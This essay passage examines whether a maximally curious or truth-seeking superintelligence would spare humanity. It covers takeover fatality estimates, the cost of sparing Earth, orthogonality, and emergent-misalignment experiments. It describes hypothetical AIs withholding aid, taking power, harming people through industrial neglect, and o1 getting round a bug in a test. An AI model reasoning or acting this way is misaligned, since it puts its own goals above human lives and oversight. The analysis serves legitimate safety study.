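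Compassion did more to get chimpanzees out of laboratories. Congress set up retirement sanctuaries in 2000, after years of campaigning by animal welfare groups. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that most research on chimpanzees was no longer necessary, because scientists had other methods. Its members split over one use, testing vaccines against hepatitis C, which infects only humans and chimpanzees. The NIH announced in 2013 that it would retire most of its chimpanzees and keep 50 in reserve. In 2015 the government gave captive chimpanzees the legal protection of an endangered species, and a few months later the NIH decided to retire the last 50.

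Cost ended the chimpanzee breeding, better methods made the experiments easier to give up, and compassion and law closed the programme. Curiosity helped only by producing those methods. The hepatitis C dispute shows that being a unique object of study offers little protection, since no other animal could have replaced the chimpanzees in those tests. A superintelligence would likewise have no substitute for humans for any question about humans.

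### Where the limits on human research came from

Doctors have also experimented on people who did not agree to it. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen defendants in a trial of Nazi doctors and officials, and set out ten conditions for experiments on humans, now known as the Nuremberg Code. A curious AI would meet some of them anyway, because it would want qualified experimenters, a design based on earlier findings, and results that it could not get any other way. The other conditions would limit what it could learn. The Code requires voluntary consent and lets subjects leave, which spoils long studies. It also forbids experiments that the experimenter expects to kill or disable someone, which would leave some questions unanswered.

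The Code did not stop a study already under way in Alabama. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 600 Black men around the town of Tuskegee, 399 of whom had syphilis. Its doctors wanted to observe the untreated disease until the men died, then examine the bodies. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the doctors withheld it, because treatment would have ended the study.

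In 1969 an official panel reviewed the Tuskegee syphilis study and let it continue. It ended in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee, gave the story to the Associated Press and the public was outraged. The researchers still had questions, but people outside the study made them stop because it was wrong. In 1974 Congress passed a law that led to review boards for research on human subjects.

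Racism made the Tuskegee study possible because it kept the doctors from caring what happened to the men. Musk's defenders could reasonably say that an AI need not share that prejudice, but a maximally curious AI would start without any concern for people, so it would not need prejudice to disregard what happened to them.

### An observer that does not help

Interference can ruin what a scientist wants to see. In the 1960s Goodall's team fed the Gombe chimpanzees bananas to bring them within view. Between 1974 and 1978 the males of one community killed the males of a neighbouring one, and critics argued that the feeding had made the animals unnaturally violent. That doubt remained for decades, until Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) compared 18 chimpanzee communities from many research sites and found that human interference did not explain the killings.

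A curious AI that wanted to know how humanity develops by itself would therefore have a reason not to interfere. This is the best reply to Alexander, and it would apply to billions of people if the AI's main question were about civilisation as a whole. The AI could still experiment on a few thousand people, as long as nobody else found out. Unlike primatologists, it would also have no undisturbed population to watch, because humanity will have built the AI, argued about it and perhaps come to depend on it. To get one, the AI would have to hide for generations or raise an isolated group that had never heard of it, and raising such a group would also be an experiment.

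Even a superintelligence that never experimented on people would leave them without help. In 虎嗅网's translation of the God Coded interview, Musk says that a superintelligence would see alliances and wars between nations much as people see groups of chimpanzees that attack each other and make up a few days later. People who watch the chimpanzees just take notes. Radar Digital also reports the comparison. Musk was explaining why national rivalries may matter less in the future, but he was also describing an observer that lets wars happen.

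Suppose a famine threatens to kill 80 million people, one percent of humanity. The AI could prevent it, but 99 percent of its subjects will survive either way, and the famine would provide data it could not otherwise get. Sending food would also interfere with the development it wants to observe. It has no reason to help, and if people or other machines tried to, it might have a reason to stop them, much as the Tuskegee doctors kept penicillin from their patients.

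It would probably intervene against a threat to the whole species, such as a nuclear war that nobody could survive, because extinction would end the study. But if a collapse left survivors, an AI that wanted to know how civilisations recover might consider the recovery worth watching, even if it took 500 years. In the God Coded interview, Musk treats the loss of Roman engineering knowledge as a warning, and says Europe struggled for about that long before it overtook Rome's technology. He has also put a copy of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which are about preserving knowledge through a galactic dark age, into orbit around the Sun.

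When polio struck the Gombe chimpanzees in 1966, Goodall's team stepped in and hid vaccine in bananas. This meant they could no longer observe how an untreated epidemic would progress, but few people would wish she had waited.

### The zookeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark imagines a more protective observer in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, safe and fed, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The zoo takes few of the AI's resources, and the AI keeps people for much the same reason humans keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It varies people's surroundings enough to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark points out that people design zoos for the visitors' happiness rather than the pandas', so humans should expect theirs to be less fulfilling than it could be.

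This would satisfy the strict meaning of preservation, and Musk's chimpanzee reserves are a milder version of it. In July 2026, according to a transcript on Cockatoo, he told *The Economist* that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". A zookeeper could also do that by feeding people, curing their diseases and encouraging them to breed. Captive animals often pace, pluck their feathers or stop breeding, and researchers learn little from them about life in the wild. A keeper with a real interest in human behaviour might therefore allow people more freedom than Tegmark supposes, but it would still set the limits.

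It might not need many people, either. Geneticists estimate the share of genetic diversity that a closed population keeps as

share kept = (1 − 1 ÷ 2N)^t

where N is the number of people who breed, assuming they contribute equally to the next generation, and t is the number of generations. Zoos often aim to keep 90 percent for a century. For humans that is about four generations, and N = 20 is enough. To keep 90 percent for 10,000 years, or 400 generations, the AI would need about 1,900 breeders, and in practice a population a few times larger.

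A collection of genes would not satisfy an AI interested in culture. Chimpanzee researchers have found more than 40 kinds of tool use that seem to be partly cultural. Wessling and colleagues describe an international plan, under a United Nations treaty, to protect the West African chimpanzees that crack nuts with hammers. Scientific interest in these chimpanzees has produced a reason to preserve their way of life as well as their species. A keeper that felt the same about people might try to save every human language. There are about 7,000, and if each needed a community of 1,000 speakers, the zoo would hold seven million people, less than a tenth of one percent of those now alive.

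## If it expanded into space, would it spare Earth?

Schmidhuber expects most curious AIs to leave Earth. In his 2017 essay for Scientific American, he argues that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that it offers far more resources than the biosphere, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Self-replicating robot factories would spread through the asteroid belt and transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and everything else they could reach within billions of years. AIs could travel as radio signals to wherever other machines had set up receivers. Humans "won't play a significant role" in this, he writes, and people who uploaded their minds to take part would have to change beyond recognition to compete.

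Schmidhuber has described AI's interest in humans differently over the years. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he once argued that AI would by default be fascinated by humans and protect them. He was less reassuring in an email interview from around 2011, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out, he answered, "Low for the next few months." He thought that attempts to ensure that all AIs were friendly "seem doomed", because once somebody published a working recipe, many users would build AIs whose goals partly conflicted with human goals. Competition for resources would then decide which goals spread. By 2017 he expected only some AIs to remain fascinated with life. Each statement offers people less protection than the one before, though all of them can be true, since one curious AI might love studying people while most of its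 competitors had other goals.

An AI that expanded into space might not spare Earth, because it could send copies of itself and keep what it already has. It would also have good reason to use the Sun before any other star. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years and is only eight light minutes away, while the next star is 4.25 light years away. Schmidhuber's own forecast is that AIs will transform the solar system first, and Earth is part of it.

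### The price of Earth's sunlight

Musk's answer, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, was that eliminating humanity would buy the AI only a "minuscule increase in the number of robots" and very few extra solar cells. Sunlight gives a way to check this. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts that the Sun gives off:

1.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Suppose the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and left a gap so that light could still reach Earth. For every ten billion robots it could have powered, it would give up four or five.

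Musk is right about the proportion, but the total is large. If each robot needed a kilowatt and the collectors were perfectly efficient, the sunlight reaching Earth could power 170 trillion robots, or about 21,000 for every person alive. The AI's choice may depend on whether it cares about the proportion or the total.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because doing so would take only a small share of its resources. He is responding to effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and some of whom argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches Earth, as a fraction of the Sun's output, to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the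 French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily spend that much on a cookie "if he wanted to", but Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants and very little on the size of his fortune.

People might try to trade for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that the calculation presupposes that both sides continue to exist. Horses went to glue factories after cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the hay they ate. Likewise, people would have to offer a superintelligence more than it could make with the same sunlight, which they could not do with ordinary labour. Their prospects are more hopeful than the horses' because a curious AI might still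 want facts about what humans do next, which nobody else can supply.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. He argues that developers train AIs to persist until they solve hard problems. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a program during a security test. The program failed to start because of a bug in the test, so the model found a way to start a new copy that printed the answer. This example may be weak evidence of how much energy a superintelligence would want, but a maximally curious AI would want more as long as more energy meant more learning.

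Commenters on LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, mostly disputed the comparison with Arnault. One noted that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. Another thought a pension was a better analogy. In that analogy, someone founds a company that makes $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and builds it into a giant, and the founder asks to keep the original $77 to avoid starving. Most people would expect Arnault to agree. A third commenter answered that humans would not be the only ones asking, because every earlier generation of AI could demand an Earth of its own.

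These replies describe what a decent billionaire might do, while Yudkowsky's essay concerns an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Musk's AI falls between the two, because it has no sympathy for the founder but may find the founder worth watching.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things. It would use the biosphere if that yielded more energy than it took to collect. He says, from memory and without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. At that rate, all life on Earth would supply less energy than the Sun gives off in half a thousandth of a second, so it would matter only to an AI that had not yet reached the Sun.

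Soares gives a second reason, unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would still use very little of what the AI owned.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Soares in the same discussion. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would probably slow it down by about a month. With differences that small, even a very weak preference about people would matter more than the resources. Humanity would pay a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, for many things it barely cares about. Christiano expected most minds to have messy preferences too, and thought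 an AI might well care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent, mainly because AIs might fight each other or kill people while seizing power.

Ryan Greenblatt reached similar numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If AIs took power against their developers' wishes, he expects that about half of the people alive would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. He sees about an 85 percent chance that such AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 70 percent chance that they would have a motive strong enough to stop industrial growth from killing people.

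These estimates give Musk's argument little support. Greenblatt counts every possible motive for sparing humans, including kindness picked up in training and payment from aliens who would like humans to survive. A maximally curious AI has no kindness. Soares also warned that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might build an improved imitation of them, much as people who save a wilderness might redesign it to suit their own taste.

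A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI with slight concern for humans wouldn't necessarily give them a slight share of its resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of the budget on apples. Similarly, even if sparing Earth meant giving up just one galaxy in a billion, an AI that prefers a galaxy to Earth would take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up that much. He agreed that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no such willingness.

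The commenter allowed one exception, an AI with a strong drive for variety, and curiosity is close to such a drive. After studying many galaxies, a curious AI could learn more from Earth than from another galaxy, so it may save Earth even though it would have found a galaxy more interesting at the start. Whether it does depends on how much it would still learn from one more galaxy.

### A test with three numbers

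Three quantities decide what a maximally curious AI does about Earth. Let f be the share of the AI's resources that it gives up by sparing the planet. Let h be the share of all obtainable knowledge that living humans add, and s the part of h that records could supply instead. If knowledge grows in proportion to resources, the AI spares Earth when

h × (1 − s) > f

Earth's sunlight is one possible value of f, but an AI with plans for the whole universe would worry more about lost time. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains why. Space is expanding faster and faster, so distant galaxies are continually passing beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here, even light. The region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year a year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the AI loses three times that fraction of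 the volume:

3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds the loss from each year of delay to one part in five billion, or about three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 percent of them out of reach. Ord therefore argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of launching them safely, by even one part in five billion.

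A curious AI might want its probes' discoveries sent home. A probe can travel only half the maximum distance and still send a signal back. That limits the AI to an eighth of the reachable volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies, but a year's delay still shrinks that volume by the same proportion.

Nobody knows h or s. For illustration, suppose living humans add a billionth of all obtainable knowledge and records could supply 90 percent of what they add. The left side of the test is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.1, or 10⁻¹⁰.

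| What sparing humans costs the AI | f | Does it spare them? |
|---|---|---|
| Half its industry, while all of it is on Earth | 0.5 | No |
| Earth's sunlight, once it uses the whole Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No |
| A year's delay in expanding across the universe | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No |
| A month's delay | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| Power to feed eight billion people in shelters | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes |

The last row starts from Yudkowsky's observation that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. Growing their food under lamps might take a hundred times that much power, which is only two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

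With these numbers, the AI would accept a month's delay to preserve humanity, but not a year's. If records could supply only half of what people add, the left side would rise to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the AI would accept every loss in the table except the first. So a small f does favour preservation, as Musk says, but h(1 − s) has to be larger than f, and he has given no reason to think it is.

Setting h at a billionth means that humans would teach the AI as much as 20 average galaxies. This guess could be too low. If most galaxies are stars, gas and dust obeying the same laws, the last billion of them might teach the AI almost nothing, and humans could easily be worth more than 20. In that case the AI would also lose less than a share f of its knowledge by giving up a share f of its resources, which makes preservation easier still. But an AI could fill those galaxies with new kinds of minds, and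 each galaxy might then teach it far more than Earth would.

### Why Earth costs more at the beginning

Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, but it has all the factories. Even Musk's Moon-launched satellites, made from lunar silicon and aluminium, would need chips from Earth at first. He talks of adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellite capacity a year. Even at the higher rate, it would take about 170 years of additions before the satellites collected as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth.

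Industry that builds more of itself would grow faster. Once the satellites collect as much sunlight as Earth receives, they would need about 31 more doublings to capture the full output of the Sun. If they doubled every year, f would fall from one half to less than one part in two billion in 31 years. Sparing people would therefore require the AI to give up the largest share of its energy in its first few decades, when it would also know least about what it might lose.

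How much the AI would lose by sharing Earth depends on its patience. Suppose it leaves half of Earth's industry to people, and its own half doubles in size every year. After a year, it has as much as it could have taken at the start. Sharing has delayed it by a year, which loses it 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe. An AI that cares only about the present would lose half of what it could have had.

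A curious AI would not necessarily be patient. Developers usually train reinforcement-learning agents to value later rewards less than earlier ones. If an AI valued next year's learning one percent less than this year's, a year's delay would reduce the value of its learning by about one percent, roughly 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe. Greenblatt lists impatience among the main reasons why a slight wish to keep people alive might not save them. He adds that an impatient AI would be less interested in seizing power and more willing to make deals.

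Humans would also make up a larger share of what an impatient AI could learn soon, since it would have few other complicated things nearby to study. This strengthens the case for sparing Earth, but probably not enough. Even if people supplied a tenth of everything the AI could learn in its first ten years, and records could replace none of it, the left side of the test would be only 0.1, compared with a loss of 0.5 on the other side.

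Competition has much the same effect as impatience. Suppose two AIs are expanding, and one grows ten percent more slowly because it is careful with Earth. When the careless one has doubled ten times, the careful one has doubled nine times and is half as large. When the careless one has doubled 31 times, the careful one is about a ninth as large. An AI that delays for a few days loses almost none of the universe, but it could lose its share of the solar system if a rival got there first. For this reason, Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

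This makes Schmidhuber's forecast less comforting. He expects an enormous variety of AIs with quickly evolving goals to compete intensely, and rejects the idea that a single AI will dominate everything. An AI that spent time and energy on preserving Earth would be at a disadvantage in that competition exactly when Earth was worth most. AIs fascinated with life might still want to protect people, but they would need either enough power to stop the others or an agreement that the others kept.

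### How neglect could kill

An AI that wasn't interested enough in people to protect them could kill them simply by building things. Its industry would produce heat, because nearly all the power a machine uses ends up as heat. Civilisation uses 20 trillion watts today, which is far too little to warm the planet much directly. But Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. A simple energy balance, which ignores changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, shows that a thousand times today's power use would warm the surface by about 10 °C. That would make much of the tropics too hot for people to survive outdoors. If power use doubled every year, it would reach that level in ten years, and four years later the surface would be hotter than boiling water.

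Greenblatt mentions boiled oceans as one way industrial growth might kill everyone. Christiano considers this kind of damage more plausible, and more important, than a Dyson sphere. The AI would have its own reasons to move heavy industry into space before the oceans boiled, since computers need cooling too, as Lovelock noted. But machines can work at temperatures that would kill a person within hours, so the AI might not hurry.

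Collectors around the Sun would instead threaten people by blocking sunlight. By the same energy balance, losing a tenth of its sunlight would cool Earth by almost 7 °C, roughly the difference between the last ice age and the present. Soares expects Earth to freeze if the AI encloses the Sun completely. Whether it would freeze depends on the design, because collectors that used the light for computing would give off the same energy as infrared heat, and some of it would reach Earth. But plants cannot live on infrared, so people on a warm, dark planet would run out of food unless someone provided lamps to grow crops.

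Mining could be worse still. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the sunlight, but it contains about half of all the rock and metal in the inner solar system. For an AI short of solid material rather than energy, f would therefore be much larger than 4.5 parts in ten billion. Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week, so an AI with the Sun's full output could do it. The dust, the heat or the loss of the air would kill people long before it finished.

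An AI that wanted to keep people could still do all of this. Greenblatt points out that it might destroy the biosphere and keep humans alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks might take only about a trillionth of its resources. By the figures in the table, leaving Earth its sunlight would take about two thousand times as many resources as sheltering everyone. A curious AI would use the extra resources only if it learned enough more from people who still had a planet to justify them.

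## Does seeking truth lead an AI to care about people?

Musk has a second argument for safety, which would apply even to an AI that had lost interest in people. He thinks an AI will behave well if it believes what is true and says what it believes, and that it becomes dangerous when its makers force falsehoods on it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”* as saying, "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI."

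### HAL and the danger of lies

In November 2025 Musk told the investor Nikhil Kamath that an AI can "go insane" if people force it to believe untrue things, because it will draw bad conclusions from them. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he credits Voltaire with the line "those who believe in absurdities can commit atrocities". In February 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also warned against making an AI say things it does not believe and giving it axioms that contradict each other.

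Musk's example both times was HAL, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its crew. As Musk tells the story, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, but to keep them from learning what it was, so HAL concluded that it had to bring them there dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie.

Clarke's novel gives him some support. In it, HAL begins to malfunction because it has to hide the purpose of the mission, although it turns on the crew only after learning that they may disconnect it. In Musk's version, however, HAL's reasoning is sound. It has no false beliefs, and its two orders do not contradict each other, since it can obey both if the astronauts are dead. But it has no wish to keep them alive. Zvi reads the story similarly, as one about an AI that does what people asked for rather than what they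 wanted. Musk's rule would have helped because permission to tell the truth would have removed HAL's motive for murder, but not if HAL had a different reason to kill the astronauts, such as their weighing too much for the ship's fuel supply.

Contradictory axioms can cause trouble in a more exact sense. In classical logic, anything at all follows from a contradiction:

1. Suppose an AI accepts both "the crew may know" and "the crew may not know".
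2. From the first it can infer "the crew may know, or killing is good", because an "or" statement is true if either part is.
3. The second rules out "the crew may know", which leaves "killing is good".

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. Real reasoners rarely draw conclusions this way, and most people hold some contradictory opinions for years without harming anyone. Removing every contradiction would not make an AI kind either, because an AI could pursue the goal of making as many paperclips as possible without contradicting itself.

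### Physicists who served dictators

Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists had sought the truth about physics and made real discoveries, but he still would not want communist scientists to become more and more powerful. Musk replied that a scientist stuck in a system does not necessarily believe in it. He said Nazi Germany had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped the Nazis, and called the physicist Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi. Musk answered that people who cannot escape a system will do physics within it.

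Both men exaggerated. The Gestapo held von Braun for about two weeks in 1944, but no court sentenced him to death. Heisenberg worked on Germany's nuclear programme but never joined the Nazi party. Musk's answer still concedes most of Patel's point. If scientists can do accurate physics for any government, their accuracy does not determine what the physics is used for. Zvi comments that such governments were content for physicists to care about getting rockets up and not about where they came down.

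When Patel asked what would make Grok seek the truth in physics, maths or science, Musk said, "Everything." He could have built a better reply on that answer. Nazism rested on false claims about race and Jewish conspiracies, and a physicist who examined those claims as carefully as his equations would have rejected them. Wider truth-seeking would therefore remove one common reason for cruelty. But people can be cruel without believing anything false. Concentration camp prisoners built von Braun's V-2 rockets in an underground factory, and thousands of them died. Von Braun visited the factory and later admitted that the conditions had been terrible. He wanted to build rockets, and more accurate information about the prisoners would not have changed that.

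Musk also told Patel that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics. A test flight can show whether an AI's beliefs about a rocket are correct, but not whether the AI cares about the people below it.

### Whether intelligence determines goals

Patel's objection is an instance of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could use that skill to make discoveries or to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind has no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

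The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A cook who knows a pan is hot lets go of it only because she does not want to get burned. But Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might plan superbly without ever forming those beliefs. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* adds that brilliant people's ethics do not seem to have depended much on their intelligence.

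The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon disagree. They argue that a superintelligence outdoes humans in practically every field, including ethics. They imagine an AI with the goal of winning at the board game Go. If it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, they see no reason it would stop before asking whether winning is worth such a crime.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could question its goal but would judge the answer by that same goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which goal led to more paperclips. It would normally keep its own, unless, say, a stronger AI offered it a huge number of paperclips to switch. A maximally curious AI could likewise argue very well that people matter for their own sake,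 but it would adopt that view as a final goal only if it expected to learn more by doing so. Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind.

Another philosopher, Peter Railton, points to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He suggests that learning to respond to facts and to ethical considerations may depend on each other, so that developers could not easily produce great intelligence without some moral sensitivity. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it, and that developers can train today's systems to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles endlessly because it earned them points. This is fairly good evidence for orthogonality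 in narrow systems, though Dung leaves open whether a wider range of abilities would restrict the goals an AI could have.

### From moral truth to moral conduct

Musk came close to claiming that there are moral truths to find when he told Kamath, citing the philosopher Spinoza, that people can have absolute morals without religion. Kamath objected that in nature a tiger eats a deer. Musk answered that a civilisation whose members murder each other freely will not be very successful. This gives people a reason not to murder, because they need each other, but a superintelligence that could prosper without human society would not have that reason.

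Moral truth would protect people from such an AI only if there are moral facts it could discover, and only if knowing those facts would move it to act on them. Philosophers call the view that moral facts exist moral realism, and the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them moral internalism. A curious AI is well suited to finding moral facts, since it would want to know about morality as much as about anything else, but it might not care about acting on them.

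In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent did so for internalism. If the two opinions were independent, the share holding both would be

0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27

or a little over a quarter. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Counting philosophers does not settle the question, but it shows that Musk's argument would need a combination of views that most specialists do not hold.

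Dung argues that internalism would not protect anyone even if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the "amoralist", a person who seems rational and strong-willed and apparently makes moral judgements, but is completely indifferent to them. Strong internalists say that an amoralist's judgements are not genuine, but they do not deny that someone could talk and act this way. A superintelligence might similarly say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalists would conclude only that it had never really judged killing to be wrong.

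The moral facts would also have to favour keeping humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a universe in which pleasure is the only good. A perfectly moral AI would then turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are nowhere near that arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the AI turns the other galaxies into hedonium. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, giving humans and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones. It also accepts that a moral AI would follow those truths whether or not its designers wanted it to.

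### Models that learned from bad advice

Musk's warning about falsehood has better support than his hope for truth, because researchers have observed something like what he warned about. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 percent of the time after the same kind of training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

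In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues came closer to Musk's concern by training GPT-4o on false statements. They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, maths and science, and paired them with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any set of wrong answers, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, but not after training on any set of correct answers. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

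Wang and colleagues then looked inside the model for the cause and found a pattern of activity that is strongest in text by morally questionable characters, which they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained versions. They suggest that a language model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and that training on bad advice brings out the characters who would give such advice. When they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning about adopting a "bad boy" persona.

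*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the training examples identified as harmful are broadly the same across models, but the most influential ones differ. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models can pass the usual tests after such repairs and still misbehave when a question resembles the original bad data.

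Falsehood does not seem to be essential to broad misalignment, however. When Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class, the misalignment did not appear. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes training GPT-4.1 on expressions of unpopular taste in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time on average. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model trained on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, took on a Hitler persona.

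| Training data | False or faulty? | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code that nobody asked for | Yes | Yes |
| Flawed code that the user asked for | Yes | No |
| Wrong advice | Yes | Yes |
| Correct advice | No | No |
| Unpopular tastes | No | Yes |
| Harmless details that match Hitler's life | No | Yes |

The effect of training a model on such answers seems to depend on what kind of character would give them. A programmer who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious, while one who writes them for a class is not. So Musk is right that training an assistant to mislead people is dangerous, but these experiments did not test political correctness, his main complaint. Training on tactful evasions might make a model act like a cautious press officer rather than a villain. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, comes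 closer to his complaint. A model trained on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers shifted its politics in the same direction on unrelated subjects. A developer who tried to cancel one slant with another could spread the opposite slant in the same way.

None of this shows that learning true statements makes an AI care about people. The models that learned from correct advice mostly stayed as they were, and OpenAI had already trained them to be considerate. Testing Musk's hope would require a model with accurate beliefs and no training in good conduct. The nearest case is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. Even before training on bad advice, it scored 7 percent on Wang and colleagues' misalignment test, partly because it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. This is weak evidence because OpenAI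 had not trained it to seek truth above all, but it had much the same knowledge as the ordinary GPT-4o and was still not reliably kind.

The same explanation could work in Musk's favour. If training an AI on bad advice makes it act like a villain, training it on careful, honest answers might make it act like an honest person, and honest characters in human writing are often kind. The introduction to Qureshi's interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's coauthors, calls it a "tantalising possibility" that good behaviour might generalise too. But the kindness would then come from what people have written about honest characters, not from truth itself. People have also written about brilliant scientists who care only about their work, and training an AI to want knowledge above all might make it act like one of them.

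### Beauty and consciousness

Musk told Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity are the three most important things for an AI to value. He again expected curiosity to lead it to support humanity, saying that exterminating people would be less interesting than watching "the continuation, if not the prosperity" of the species. The phrase can mean that prosperity would be even better or that continuation alone would be enough, and which of these a curious AI preferred would depend only on what interested it.

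When Kamath asked about beauty, Musk said that it was hard to describe, "but you know it when you see it". Whether an AI's sense of beauty would protect people depends on what the AI finds beautiful. A superintelligence could admire galaxies, crystals and mathematical proofs without needing anyone alive. If it took its tastes from human art, it would want to keep the paintings and cathedrals, but these have already outlived their makers. An AI that loved wilderness might prefer an Earth with far fewer people. The experiment with unpopular tastes suggests that an AI's taste can affect its character, so developers may have a reason to care about it, but the experiment doesn't show that taste would give the AI a reason to keep humans.

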